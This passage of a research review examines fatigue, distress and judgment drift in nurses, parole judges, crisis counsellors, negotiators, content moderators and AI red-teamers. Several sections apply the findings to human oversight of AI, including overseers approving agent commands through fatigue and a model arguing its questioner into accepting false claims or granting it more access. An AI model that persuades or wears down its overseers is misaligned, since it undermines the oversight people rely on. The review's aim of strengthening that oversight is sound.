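The Bayes factors in the last column measure how much better the data fit no effect than an effect in the predicted direction. They overstate the evidence for no effect. A Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the researchers consider plausible beforehand, and the stated plan allowed for very large ones, which makes a small real effect look like none. The team designed the study to detect an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations. If the calculation instead assumes effects of roughly that size, the published estimate for urgency late in a shift fits both hypotheses about equally well. The two tests around breaks still favour no effect by about ten to one or more.

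In the Swedish data, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8 per cent of calls at around eight in the morning, 19.3 per cent at around six in the evening and 21.1 per cent at around midnight. Andersson and colleagues think this reflects who calls at those hours, since people may ring with different problems when their local clinic is closed. The pattern could easily be mistaken for decision fatigue in a study that used time of day as its measure of fatigue, as many earlier ones did.

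### Where the two studies disagree

The Swedish study collected nearly 60 times as many calls as the Scottish one, but its main tests use only small parts of the data, and its test of urgency around breaks is slightly smaller than the Scottish study. Its larger comparison of morning and afternoon nurses doesn't contradict the Scottish result, because Allan and colleagues also found no effect of total time at work. Some of the morning nurses may also have just come back from lunch. The two studies therefore conflict only over what happens between breaks.

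The Swedish study, by Andersson and colleagues, gives the better evidence on that. Allan and colleagues counted any gap of 15 minutes between calls as a break, and such gaps are more common when the lines are quiet. At the busiest times, NHS 24 gave priority to urgent calls and had nurses ring the other callers back later. The analysis left out those return calls, so the remaining calls may have been more urgent when nurses were going longest without a break. The researchers adjusted for the hour of day, which would account for a regular evening peak but not an unexpected rush. Andersson and colleagues also inferred breaks from gaps, but they required calls in quick succession both before and after the gap, so the periods they compared were about equally busy.

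The size of the Scottish effect is also hard to reconcile with the Swedish result. A 20.5 per cent increase in the odds per hour is equivalent to roughly 0.1 standard deviations, while the Swedish interval for urgency before a break ends at 0.02. However, five calls can take less than an hour in Sweden, where half of calls last under seven minutes, so some nurses may not have worked long enough to tire.

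Julia Allan, who led the Scottish study, reviewed the Swedish one. Communications Psychology's *Peer Review File* shows that she and a colleague suggested counting only gaps of up to 40 minutes as breaks, instead of the proposed 60, and the team did so. She later called the study "elegantly designed" and agreed that its data justified its conclusions. But she asked whether software that guides nurses through their decisions might reduce the effect of fatigue on those decisions. Nurses in both countries have such software, so it can't easily explain why the results differ, but the results may be less applicable to people who work without it. Allan also argued that even if boredom or lost motivation causes the changes seen in other studies, employers still have a reason to deal with them.

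Other healthcare research is just as divided. *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2025) found 82 relevant publications, and 45 per cent of their quantitative tests showed a significant effect. That is far more than chance alone would produce, but publication bias and confounding by time of day could account for some of it. The review also found that researchers defined decision fatigue inconsistently and measured it poorly.

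Decision fatigue could explain a drift towards either approval or refusal among AI overseers. A nurse's referral is both the easy choice and the safe one, but for a programmer who supervises a coding agent, approving a command is easier and refusing it is safer. If the late-session decline among Anthropic's testers was real, it fits a drift towards the easy choice. A useful test would need a direction predicted in advance and, unlike the helpline studies, decisions with known right answers.

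### The parole judges

Much of the interest in decision fatigue comes from a study of Israeli parole hearings. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings by eight judges, who stopped twice a day to eat. At the start of each session, judges granted about 65 per cent of requests. The rate fell to nearly zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65 per cent after the break.

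Danziger and colleagues suggested that tired judges choose the easier option of refusing a prisoner's request. Refusals took 5.2 minutes on average, compared with 7.4 for favourable rulings, and the written reasons for them were about half as long. The researchers argued that the order of cases was arbitrary because it depended on when lawyers arrived, and that judges knew nothing about a case until the prisoner appeared.

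Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected that the order of cases was not random. People involved in the hearings told them that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in a session, and these prisoners were less likely to get parole. They also said that judges tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they took legal representation into account.

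Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, showed how a judge who never tires could produce much the same curve. Suppose the judge wants to stop for lunch and avoids starting a case that looks long. Favourable rulings take longer, so they are more likely to wait until after the break. In one of Glöckner's simulations, with five minutes left, 12 per cent of favourable cases would be short enough to fit in, compared with 46 per cent of unfavourable ones. Since 36 per cent of all cases were favourable, the share of favourable rulings among cases the judge could still start is

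(0.36 × 0.12) ÷ (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) ≈ 0.13

or 13 per cent, even though the judge decides every case on its merits. The postponed cases then raise the rate of favourable rulings at the start of the next session.

This explanation requires the judge to guess how long the next case will take, perhaps from the thickness of the file or the presence of a lawyer. When Glöckner's simulation left out this foresight, it produced a much smaller decline, of about 15 per cent. That decline arose partly because Danziger and colleagues had left out the last 5 per cent of cases in each session. The simulation gives good reason to think the original study overestimated the effect, but it doesn't show that there was no effect.

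Two of the original researchers returned to the subject in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025). The team collected 804 rulings from the same setting and kept the cases at the end of each session. Approvals fell from about 60 per cent to about 30, roughly half the decline in the original study. The team found little evidence that lawyers or judges' time management explained the decline. But they report that officials said the prison service set the order of cases at random, whereas according to the 2011 paper it depended on when lawyers arrived. Only about 40 per cent of prisoners in the new data had a lawyer. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and the argument for a causal effect depends on how the order was set.

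Unlike the helpline studies, the new study also measured what happened after the decision. It estimates that each percentage-point increase in a prisoner's chance of parole reduced the chance of a return to prison by 0.6 points. If that is right, the extra refusals late in a session led to more people returning to prison, so they were not the safer choice. This estimate also assumes that the order of cases was arbitrary.

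The fall from 65 per cent to almost nothing is therefore not a believable measure of how tiredness affects a judge. The smaller decline may be real, but Meier and colleagues acknowledge that hunger or mood, rather than fatigue, could be the cause.

### Ego depletion

Danziger and colleagues drew on the theory of ego depletion, which holds that self-control uses up a limited mental resource. In a typical experiment, people do one task that requires self-control and then do worse on another. If making decisions drained the same resource, a judge or nurse who had made many decisions would have less of it left for the next.

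The effect almost disappeared when many laboratories tested it together. Glöckner cites a 2016 replication in which 23 laboratories tested 2,142 people and found a difference of 0.04 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-site preregistered paradigmatic test of the ego-depletion effect*, then tested 3,531 people in 36 laboratories, using two different procedures, and found a difference of 0.06, also not significant. An exploratory analysis that included people excluded from the planned analysis found a difference of 0.08, which was significant but tiny, and the effect seemed larger in people who reported more fatigue.

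These failures remove the main theoretical reason to expect decision fatigue after a short series of choices. They are weaker evidence about long shifts, because a brief laboratory task may not tire people much. They also do not rule out the possibility Allan and colleagues raise, that people stop wanting to make the effort rather than run out of the capacity for it.

### Rules about how to sound

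Helpline staff have to manage their own feelings while making decisions, much more than judges or baggage screeners do. The sociologist Arlie Hochschild called this emotional labour in *The Managed Heart* (1983), a book based largely on flight attendants, whose airline expected warmth, and bill collectors, whose employers expected the opposite. She distinguished surface acting, in which a person displays a feeling they don't have, from deep acting, in which they try to produce the feeling itself. A helpline worker might use a friendly voice with an insulting caller, or try to feel friendly, perhaps by imagining that the caller is frightened.

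Most research on how emotional labour harms workers relies on questionnaires, but Lori Goldberg and Alicia Grandey ran an experiment for *Display Rules Versus Display Autonomy* (2007). Participants in a simulated call centre took orders from three "customers", one of whom was hostile to some participants. The researchers told some participants to sound enthusiastic and hide any frustration, and let others express themselves as they liked. Those who had to sound cheerful reported more exhaustion afterwards and made more mistakes on the order form.

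The rules seem to have caused exhaustion and errors separately. Surface acting, but not deep acting, accounted for the extra exhaustion. The rules increased errors directly rather than through surface acting, possibly because people who monitor their own voice have less attention left for the order. Reducing staff exhaustion might therefore not reduce errors. Hostility also raised exhaustion, and it increased errors during the hostile call itself.

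The experiment involved order forms and only three calls, so it differs greatly from a year spent judging whether callers are in danger. Still, it supports one simple precaution. Employers can tell people who question an AI system to be as blunt as they like, because they don't need to protect its feelings. People who have to play a part during a test would not get this relief.

### Counsellors on crisis lines

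Crisis counsellors listen to people who may be about to kill themselves, and they have to stay calm while assessing how great the danger is. If distress damages judgment, these assessments should get worse as it builds. Crisis lines can check this, since they know when each call took place and supervisors can listen in.

Research has mostly measured how the counsellors feel. In a 2018 review, Taneile Kitchingman and colleagues found only seven studies of telephone crisis workers that met their criteria. These gave preliminary evidence of vicarious trauma, stress, burnout and psychiatric symptoms. The review also found signs that distressed workers may respond less well to callers, but the evidence was too limited to establish this.

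In a 2007 study by Brian Mishara and colleagues, observers listened silently to 2,611 calls at 14 American crisis centres. Helpers did not consistently assess the risk of suicide, and the quality of calls varied greatly between centres. The study compared centres and styles of helping, but not the early and late hours of a shift, so it did not link quality to fatigue. Its results suggest that tired counsellors are only part of the problem, since more breaks won't fix a centre where even rested staff fail to ask about suicide.

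The data on Scottish nurses link strain to decisions more closely. In an earlier analysis of the same project, Allan and colleagues found that nurses who reported frequent slips of attention and memory were more likely to refer callers to other services. Unlike the slips, the referrals were recorded decisions, but a referral is not an error. The analysis also compares different nurses, and those who notice their own slips may simply be more careful people.

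A crisis line could settle much of this by having assessors score recorded calls without knowing how long the counsellor had been working. It could compare counsellors near the end of a shift with others who had just started, using calls from the same time of night. For a fair comparison, it would have to assign callers to counsellors without regard to risk, as the Swedish helpline roughly did with its queue. Until then, crisis counsellors' distress is only weak evidence that their assessments get worse, though it is a good reason to look after them.

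### Why police negotiators work in teams

Police negotiators may talk for hours with someone who has barricaded themselves in a building or is threatening to jump from a bridge. The New York City police set up the first widely copied negotiation team in the early 1970s, after the killing of Israeli hostages at the Munich Olympics. Practices differ, but police forces usually separate three jobs that an overseer of an AI system often does alone.

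One person, the primary negotiator, does the talking. Having a single speaker helps build trust and avoid contradictory promises. A second negotiator, often called the coach, listens but normally stays silent, and passes notes with suggestions or points the primary has missed. The coach doesn't have to think of what to say next, so they can pay more attention to a change in tone or a detail that conflicts with something said an hour earlier. They can also notice when the primary is getting tired, angry or too attached to one approach.

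An incident commander, who stays out of the conversation, decides whether to grant a demand or send in armed officers. The negotiator can gain time by saying truthfully that the decision is someone else's. The separation also means a negotiator who has spent hours building sympathy with the subject doesn't have to judge alone whether the subject is sincere.

Negotiators have no universal time limit. Teams plan relief in advance for long incidents, and a leader may replace a negotiator who is exhausted or has stopped making progress. The coach is a natural replacement because they have heard the conversation and need little briefing. But replacing the primary negotiator can damage the trust they have built, which gives teams a reason to delay the change.

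The evidence for this structure is mostly experience and reviews of past incidents. Vincent Van Hasselt and colleagues reported in 2006 that an FBI course improved negotiators' active listening in role-played crises. This result supports the training, but it doesn't show whether a coach prevents mistakes or when a tired negotiator should stop. The many sieges that end peacefully can't show this either, because some would have ended that way with one negotiator and no coach.

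Commanders who leave negotiation to others may avoid its pressure, but they may also fail to understand what it has achieved. The 1993 siege at Waco, Texas, illustrates this risk. On 12 March, after two people had left the building, the FBI's commander ordered its electricity cut off, against the negotiators' advice. Gary Noesner, who led the negotiators for the first half of the siege, argued that such moves punished the people inside for cooperating.

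The coach is probably the most useful part of this arrangement for someone who questions an AI system. A second person could read the conversation as it happens, check the model's claims against other sources and tell the questioner when they start conceding points without new evidence. Relief would also be easier than in a siege, because the questioner can usually stop at any time without endangering anyone and the replacement can read the full transcript before continuing.

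Someone who has not taken part in the exchange could make the decisions with serious consequences, such as whether to give the model more access. But this person, like the coach, could be persuaded by the same arguments if they read the whole exchange. They could instead start with the test results and the model's actions, and read its arguments only after recording a first judgment. Anthropic's auto mode has a similar restriction, in that its classifier never sees the agent's explanations. Judging by Waco, the person deciding would still need to hear from the questioner before acting.

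Researchers could test these ideas in a laboratory by having people question a model that sometimes argues for false claims. Half of the people would have a coach, and the researchers would count how many false claims each group accepted in the first hour and in the fourth.

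## Content moderators

Content moderators review what people post online and remove whatever breaks a platform's rules. The work can be as upsetting as answering a crisis line. It consists of hundreds of short decisions a day, and employers score many of them for accuracy. Researchers should be able to use those scores to find out whether distress makes moderators worse at the job, but so far they have mostly studied the distress itself.

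### The job

When users or software flag a post, it joins a queue, where a moderator decides whether it breaks a rule and, if so, which one. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) reports that each decision takes about 10 to 30 seconds. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) reports that moderators judge roughly 700 to 2,000 items a day. The items range from spam to depictions of torture, beheadings and the abuse of children.

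Employers may expect moderators to be right in more than 95 per cent of cases, according to *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, or in 98 per cent, according to Lewitzka and colleagues. Even the stricter target allows 20 mistakes in every 1,000 items. An auditor usually rechecks a sample of decisions, and "accuracy" means agreement with the auditor. The right answer changes whenever the platform revises its rules, so a moderator's score can drop even if they are just as attentive as before. A single score also doesn't show whether a moderator tends to approve posts that break the rules or remove posts that don't. If 5 per cent of the posts in a queue break the rules, a moderator who approved everything would score 95 per cent.

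Many platforms outsource the work. Journalists valued the industry at $8 billion in 2024, according to *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025). Working conditions, including pay, vary widely. In *I've Seen Enough* (2025), Gauthier, Ali and colleagues surveyed 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. Of these moderators, 79 per cent earned the equivalent of $30,000 a year or less. Among 19 moderators in the Seattle area, 58 per cent earned at least $90,000. Quotas can make it hard for moderators to take a break.

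### How distressed moderators are

Spence and DeMarco surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company that serves the entertainment industry. The moderators completed the CORE-10, a ten-question scale of psychological distress scored from 0 to 40, and separate scales of secondary trauma and wellbeing. The study repeated an earlier survey of moderators whom the same team had recruited through professional networks and social media.

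| | Earlier survey | 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy range on the distress scale | 6.9% | 24.4% |
| Moderate to severe distress | 34.6% | 24.4% |
| Distress score of 13 or more, which often accompanies depression | 47.6% | 33.8% |
| Low wellbeing | 27.4% | 28.8% |

The newer figures are probably more accurate for an ordinary workforce, because 80 per cent of the company's moderators took part. The earlier survey's response rate is unknown, and people harmed by the job may have been more likely to answer it. But the newer survey covers only one company, and its managers passed on the link.

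Other accounts of the earlier survey say that 93.1 per cent of moderators were in distress. This figure is misleading. It seems to come from subtracting the 6.9 per cent in the healthy range from 100, so it includes everyone with a low or mild score. In the original survey, 53.0 per cent scored above the cut-off that separates clinical from non-clinical samples, so the larger figure also counts about 40 per cent of the sample who did not pass that cut-off. The same subtraction would give 76 per cent for the 2025 sample.

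In the 2025 survey, moderators who saw distressing material every day scored 4.5 points higher on the distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly, and 4.7 points higher than those who saw it less often. On the secondary trauma scale, which runs from 17 to 85, the gaps were 8.7 and 8.9 points. Moderators who saw such material weekly or monthly scored almost the same as those who saw it less often, so the pattern looks more like a jump at daily exposure than the dose-response effect Spence and DeMarco describe.

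Wellbeing did not differ reliably with exposure. This is odd, since moderators with more distress generally had much lower wellbeing. The survey may have been too small to detect a modest difference, so the result is weak evidence that daily exposure does not reduce wellbeing.

### What a single survey can't establish

Moderators in both surveys answered only once, so the results can't show that the material caused their distress. They also reported their own exposure, and someone who is already anxious or depressed may find more of the queue distressing, or remember more of it. Neither survey measured people before they took the job or included those who had quit. If the worst affected leave, a survey of current staff understates the harm. The apparent harm also depends on the job used for comparison. Of the 89 moderators in the 2025 survey who had moved from customer support, half said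 their wellbeing had improved.

Questionnaires and clinical interviews can also give different results. In the Seattle sample, 5 of 19 moderators scored above the questionnaire's cut-off for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), but trained interviewers diagnosed it in only one. The interviewers still found more symptoms among moderators than among 26 data labellers and technical support workers. Three moderators and nobody in the other group had a current mood disorder. Gauthier and colleagues describe this as an eightfold difference in risk, but that estimate is based on only three cases. Three months later, the groups no longer differed in depression or mood disorders.

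That follow-up is one of the few attempts to track moderators over time. Negative thoughts at the start, such as "I'm a loser", predicted depression three months later. But the analysis did not adjust for how depressed the moderators already were. Depressed people tend to have such thoughts, so the result may mainly show that depression lasts. Microsoft funded the study but had no part in its design or analysis.

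*Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a 35-year-old woman in Barcelona with no psychiatric history who developed PTSD after five years as a moderator. She had daily panic attacks and intrusive images of what she had seen, which included the sexual abuse of children, and she avoided her own son. Treatment helped only partly. Her symptoms closely matched the content of her work, which strengthens the evidence for a link between the two, but a single case cannot show how common such injuries are.

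### Measuring their decisions

None of these surveys tested whether distressed moderators made more mistakes. Intrusive memories and poor sleep could both lead to mistakes by interfering with attention. But airport screeners who worked for an hour without a break detected just as many threats, even though they felt slightly more distressed.

Moderation companies could test at fairly low cost whether long shifts and violent posts affect moderators' judgment. They already audit decisions and record when people made them, so they could compare accuracy early and late in a shift, or before and after a week in a violent queue. To track people's standards over months, they could occasionally put the same few hundred posts back into the queue and score the decisions against one fixed version of the rules. New moderators would need to judge the same posts, so that the company could separate the effects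 of experience from those of a change in the rules. The set should include plenty of harmless posts to show how often moderators flag posts wrongly, as well as how often they catch harmful ones.

Spence and DeMarco point out that findings about employees' mental health could expose a company to lawsuits, which gives companies a reason to keep such findings private. Spence and DeMarco's own data remain private at the employer's request.

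### Whether repetition makes false claims seem true

People tend to rate a claim as more accurate if they have come across it before, even when it is false. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. It could be a particular problem for moderators, who see the same rumours again and again. Former Facebook moderators have told reporters that they began to believe the conspiracy theories in their queues.

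In *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024) tested this with 199 moderators at TaskUs, an outsourcing company. The moderators, mostly in India and the Philippines, took part during their shifts. They first rated how interesting they found 16 headlines about COVID-19, half of them false. After some questionnaires, they rated the accuracy of 48 headlines, including the original 16.

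The moderators judged 48.5 per cent of the repeated headlines to be true, compared with 45.3 per cent of the new ones. On the six-point accuracy scale, repetition raised their ratings by 0.10 points. The difference between true and false headlines was 0.66 points, so the moderators relied much more on the content than on familiarity.

Repetition raised belief in true and false headlines by about the same amount, so it seems to have lowered people's threshold for believing a headline rather than their ability to tell true from false. A moderator affected this way would flag fewer false headlines, but also fewer true ones by mistake.

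In a second experiment, with 239 other moderators, some rated how accurate the first 16 headlines were instead of how interesting. This removed the effect for false headlines. The estimated benefit was 0.15 points, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.28, so its size is uncertain. However, Lin and colleagues found similar results in online samples of 997 people in India and 1,184 in the Philippines. Rating accuracy works by making people judge each claim when they first see it. General warnings that some claims may be false seem to do less. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* found no reliable difference between experiments with and without such warnings.

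It is unclear how much of this happens at work. A moderator in a misinformation queue already has to ask whether a claim is true, which is similar to the condition that prevented the effect in the experiment. The risk may be greater for someone who checks the same posts for threats or nudity and has no reason to consider whether they are true. The moderators in the experiment also saw each headline only once before the final rating, whereas a popular rumour can keep appearing in a queue for weeks. Four of the eight researchers worked for TaskUs, though the team registered its plans in advance and published its data.

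### Whether people get used to hate speech

Moderators could also come to find hateful posts less offensive, and so let more of them through. *Online interventions for reducing hate speech and cyberhate*, a systematic review, cites a 2018 study by Wiktor Soral and colleagues as evidence that exposure to hate speech makes prejudice seem normal and increases bias against the groups it targets. Soral and colleagues used two surveys and an experiment to argue that people who often encounter hate speech become less sensitive to it, which makes them more prejudiced. The surveys can't show whether the exposure or the prejudice came first, since prejudiced people may spend more time where hate speech is common.

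Brain imaging offers some indirect support. In *Exposure to hate speech deteriorates neurocognitive mechanisms*, participants who had read hate speech for about 15 minutes showed a weaker response to other people's pain in a brain region involved in understanding what others think and feel. This was true whether the person in pain was Polish or Arab. However, a weaker brain response does not establish that a moderator would make wrong decisions about posts.

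A larger experiment put people in a position closer to a moderator's. In *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025) asked 2,622 people in Germany and the United States to judge eight invented social media posts each and say what should happen to the posts and their senders. Some people answered questions about free speech before this task and others after it. Those who answered afterwards were less tolerant of extreme opinions and less supportive of an uncensored internet, although Munzert and colleagues also report some desensitisation. So people may react less strongly to a hateful post and still want stricter rules.

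Moderators' standards may plausibly drift, but the evidence does not show in which direction. The repetition experiment and the work of Soral and colleagues suggest that moderators would accept more. The experiment by Munzert and colleagues partly suggests the opposite, as does the earlier finding that people widen a vague category when clear examples become rare. All of these studies concern headlines, attitudes or brief tasks. Professional moderators also have written rules and an auditor, which should keep their standards steadier than those of volunteers relying on their feelings.

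### Blurred and grey images

Some platforms let moderators blur disturbing images or turn them greyscale. This is meant to reduce the shock while leaving enough detail for a correct decision.

In 2019, Karunakaran and Ramakrishnan tested altered images on working moderators, who reviewed ordinary images for two weeks and then grey or blurred ones for two weeks. According to Lewitzka and colleagues, the 76 people with grey images reported more positive feelings than before, while the 37 with blurred images reported fewer and found the blur frustrating. Neither change reduced negative feelings. Everyone saw the ordinary images first and knew that something had changed, so some of the improvement may have come from expecting it.

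In 2020 Das and colleagues tested several kinds of image blurring on volunteers. Those who could adjust the blur with a slider felt better afterwards than those who saw unblurred images, but those with a fixed blur did not. The researchers reported that adjustable blurring did not make people slower or less accurate. The benefit may have come from control over each image.

In a stricter test, Lewitzka and colleagues randomly assigned 309 online participants to judge 32 images, 24 of them disturbing, in their original form, blurred or in grey. The task made people more anxious and lowered their mood by about the same amount in all three groups. The groups also had similar numbers of intrusive memories over the next five minutes. Participants who saw blurred images said they had tried hard to imagine the missing details, which could have cancelled out any benefit of blurring.

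In a second experiment, 365 people chose their own image format. Seventy per cent chose the original images, and about half of them said they did so to make accurate decisions. People who chose altered images fared no better, and they rated their intrusive memories as more distressing, perhaps because more sensitive people chose those images. Yet two-thirds of those who chose grey images said that the grey had softened them, so an employer who relied only on staff opinion could have concluded that the tool worked.

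Accuracy hardly differed. Of 14 images that clearly broke the rules, people in the first experiment flagged an average of 13.56 in the original form, 13.45 with blur and 13.43 in grey. But the researchers had excluded 15 people who misjudged more than three of those images and 40 who made a mistake on a harmless or ambiguous one. They had also replaced or adjusted any image that testers could not make out through the blur. The comparison therefore covers careful people and easy violations, and blur would probably reduce accuracy most on borderline cases.

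Software can also tone down offensive wording in text. In *HateBuffer* (2025), people who reviewed hate speech softened in this way took longer and, by the study's measures, were no less tired. A tool that slows moderators down could add to the pressure on those with a daily quota.

### Limits on exposure, and rotation

Another approach is to limit the time moderators spend with the worst material. Gauthier and colleagues found no reliable link between daily hours of exposure and symptoms, but most of the moderators they studied spent about four hours a day or less on distressing content. That range is too narrow to show the effects of eight hours a day, and it may be narrow because employers had already set limits.

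If the step in the 2025 survey reflects cause and effect, seeing disturbing material once a week would be better for moderators than seeing it every day, but this would require more people. Suppose a company has 20 hours of such material to review each working day, and nobody may spend more than four hours a day on it. Five people could cover it if they worked on it daily. If each worked on it only one day in five, the company would need 25 people, all trained in the rules for the worst content. Each would get a fifth of the practice, and the total exposure would stay the same.

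Whether rotation is better overall depends on how harm increases with exposure. If occasional exposure does almost no damage, as the survey tentatively suggests, rotation prevents much suffering, but if damage grows in proportion to hours of exposure, rotation only shares it more fairly. Rotation could also lower accuracy, since people with less practice may miss more, or raise it, since a change of queue may help those who have grown used to what they see. Spence and DeMarco recommend rotating the type of content and making breaks compulsory, but their survey did not test either. *HateBuffer* cites a standard recommendation of 7.5 minutes' rest after every 50 minutes of review.

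What moderators do during breaks may affect their stress. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which moderators looked at cute or awe-inspiring pictures during breaks. Those with more than two years' experience reported more stress as a result.

### Counselling and resilience training

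In the 2025 survey, about two-thirds of moderators used their company's wellbeing service at least occasionally. They had lower secondary trauma scores than those who never used it but were no less distressed. Distressed people have more reason to seek counselling, so this doesn't show that it fails to relieve distress. Sixty-one per cent of all moderators surveyed said that the service made them feel valued or heard, and 40 per cent said that it improved their mental health. About three in ten worried at least somewhat about confidentiality, and they were markedly more distressed. Employers can ease that worry by keeping counsellors' records away from managers.

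TaskUs offers its moderators a resilience programme during paid time. Savio and colleagues followed 311 of them with surveys over 18 months. The sessions taught skills such as calming the nervous system and managing inner speech. Secondary traumatic stress did not change significantly, while burnout rose a little and resilience fell a little. The researchers interpret the stable stress scores as a sign that the programme may protect moderators.

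The study can't show that, because it had no comparison group. Moderators without the programme might have stayed just as stable, particularly since TaskUs screens applicants for their ability to cope. All six authors worked for TaskUs. The last measurement came when moderators had been in the job for 11 to 16 months, not 18, and only 131 of the 311 completed it.

The people missing from the last survey seem to have been doing worse than those who took it. Based on the published averages, their mean burnout score at the middle survey was about 19.4, against 17.7 for those who went on to the last one. That gap is larger than the rise in burnout that the study reports. Some had started too late to reach a third survey, but others may have left because of the strain, and the company's data do not show which.

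Savio and colleagues argue that it would be unethical to deny some moderators the programme for the sake of a comparison. They suggest comparing different versions of the programme instead. A company introducing a new programme could also start it at randomly chosen sites a few months before the others. Such a trial could record audit scores too. The existing study contains no data on accuracy, so it cannot show whether the programme protects moderators' judgment.

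### What AI filters leave for people

Automated systems now remove most content that breaks the rules, and people review the cases that are difficult for software. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would focus its automated systems on serious violations, such as terrorism and the sexual exploitation of children, and would usually wait for users to report milder ones. Filters can spare moderators from seeing copies of known abuse images, but they can also remove the spam and other harmless posts that used to give moderators some relief.

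Filtering also makes accuracy scores harder to interpret. Suppose a moderator gets 900 easy posts and judges 99 per cent of them correctly, and 100 hard posts and judges 80 per cent of them correctly. The overall score is

(900 × 0.99 + 100 × 0.80) ÷ 1,000 = 0.971

or 97.1 per cent. If a filter then takes over 800 of the easy posts, the score becomes

(100 × 0.99 + 100 × 0.80) ÷ 200 = 0.895

or 89.5 per cent. The moderator now misses a 95 per cent target without having become any worse at the job. A manager might put the fall down to fatigue, or discipline the moderator for it. To avoid this, the company has to compare scores on posts of similar difficulty.

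### Courts and unions

Courts have dealt mainly with the harm to moderators. A Spanish court ruled that the work had caused a moderator's mental illness, and companies have paid tens of millions of dollars in settlements to moderators with PTSD. In Kenya, former Facebook moderators sued Meta and its contractor, and by December 2024 a doctor had diagnosed PTSD in more than 140 of them. Because they were suing over their injuries, their diagnoses can't be used to estimate how common PTSD is among moderators in general.

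In April 2025, moderators' unions from several countries formed a global alliance in Nairobi. Its demands include limits on exposure to disturbing material, realistic quotas, and mental health support that continues after moderators leave the job. Lower quotas could plausibly improve moderators' decisions as well as their health, though that would need testing. In July 2025, TikTok moderators in Berlin went on strike over a plan to replace them with AI and outside contractors.

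### People who review AI output

Little of the research on moderators covers the people companies pay to label AI training data and grade what models produce. The data labellers in Gauthier and colleagues' comparison group did not expect to see anything distressing in their jobs, so their results reveal little about someone who grades violent or sexual output all day. Gauthier and colleagues expect that people who do such work, including those who role-play abuse to test a model, could face risks similar to moderators'.

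In September 2025 The Guardian reported that some contract workers who rated answers from Google's AI models had to review violent or sexual output they had not expected when they took the job. One worker's time limit for each task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15. A rater with half the time has less chance to check a doubtful answer, even when calm and rested. An employer could measure that effect within days by randomly assigning raters different time limits and including answers with known errors among the real ones.

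## Testers who play the attacker against AI models

Unlike content moderators, who judge material that other people have made, red-teamers must themselves get an AI model to produce something harmful before a real abuser does. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes how red-teamers take on the persona of a harasser, trafficker or terrorist, invent a plan such a person might follow, judge the model's answers, document the exchange and start again. Some first study how extremist groups talk.

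### Why attacking might be worse than reviewing

Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, call this work "interactional labor" and argue that it carries risks of its own. People who take part in something distressing can fare worse than people who only witness it. American veterans who had killed in war had more PTSD symptoms than other veterans, even after researchers adjusted for exposure to violence.

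Pendse and colleagues offer two explanations. One is moral injury, the guilt and shame that can follow when people do, witness or fail to prevent something that violates their deepest beliefs. The other is a gap between how people see themselves and how they think they ought to be. For example, a red-teamer who becomes good at thinking like an abuser may start to wonder what kind of person that makes them.

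Red-teamers know they are hurting nobody, but Pendse and colleagues argue that simulated harm can still distress the person who inflicts it. They cite a virtual version of a famous experiment as evidence.

### Shocks for a virtual woman

In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give another person stronger and stronger electric shocks for wrong answers in a memory test. The shocks were fake, but the volunteers didn't know that, and in one version 65 per cent continued to the maximum.

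In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006) replaced the victim with a computer-generated woman. All 34 participants knew she was artificial. Twenty-three saw and heard her protest, and near the end she slumped forward and stopped responding. The other 11 saw her only for a few seconds at the start, then received her answers as text, with no protests.

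| | Saw and heard her | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 23 | 11 |
| Gave all 20 shocks | 17 | 11 |
| Wanted to stop before the end | 12 | 1 |
| Median wait before calling her silence "incorrect", second-to-last question | 23 s | 7 s |
| Average heart rate at rest, early and late in the test | 70, 74, 78 | 78, 82, 79 |

The first group's results show that people can find it stressful to hurt a character they know is artificial. The table slightly understates this, because the analysis left out a participant who stopped after five shocks.

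The text-only condition is closer to most red-teaming, and its results are much weaker. Pendse and colleagues point out that this group still showed signs of stress compared with the resting period. The group's heart rates rose at first, but by no more than the other group's, and then fell almost back to the resting level. Starting an unfamiliar task could explain this pattern.

However, the two groups differed both in whether they could see the woman and in whether she protested. Slater and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how people would have reacted to written protests. A model can answer a red-teamer with a vivid story, an image or a voice, so the text-only group's calm is only mildly reassuring.

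The experiment also does not show that distress lasts. Pendse and colleagues cite it as evidence of "extended states of distress", but the shocks took about ten minutes and the measurements ended with the session. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a review, cites a critic's ethical objection that the experiment could traumatise people, which is not evidence that it did.

### What red-teamers say about the work

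*AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) draws on a survey of 67 people and interviews with 22, conducted in the summer of 2023. Most were content moderators or data labellers, and only nine survey respondents and seven interviewees did any red-teaming. Zhang and colleagues found that the better people were at making a model produce harmful output, the worse they could feel about themselves.

Across the whole survey, people rated their sleep between fair and good on average, and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. Those who worked with harmful content for longer stretches tended to sleep worse. Most of the sample spent 30 to 40 hours a week on such content, but the red-teamers spent a median of 15, so they may have had less exposure than full-time red-teamers would.

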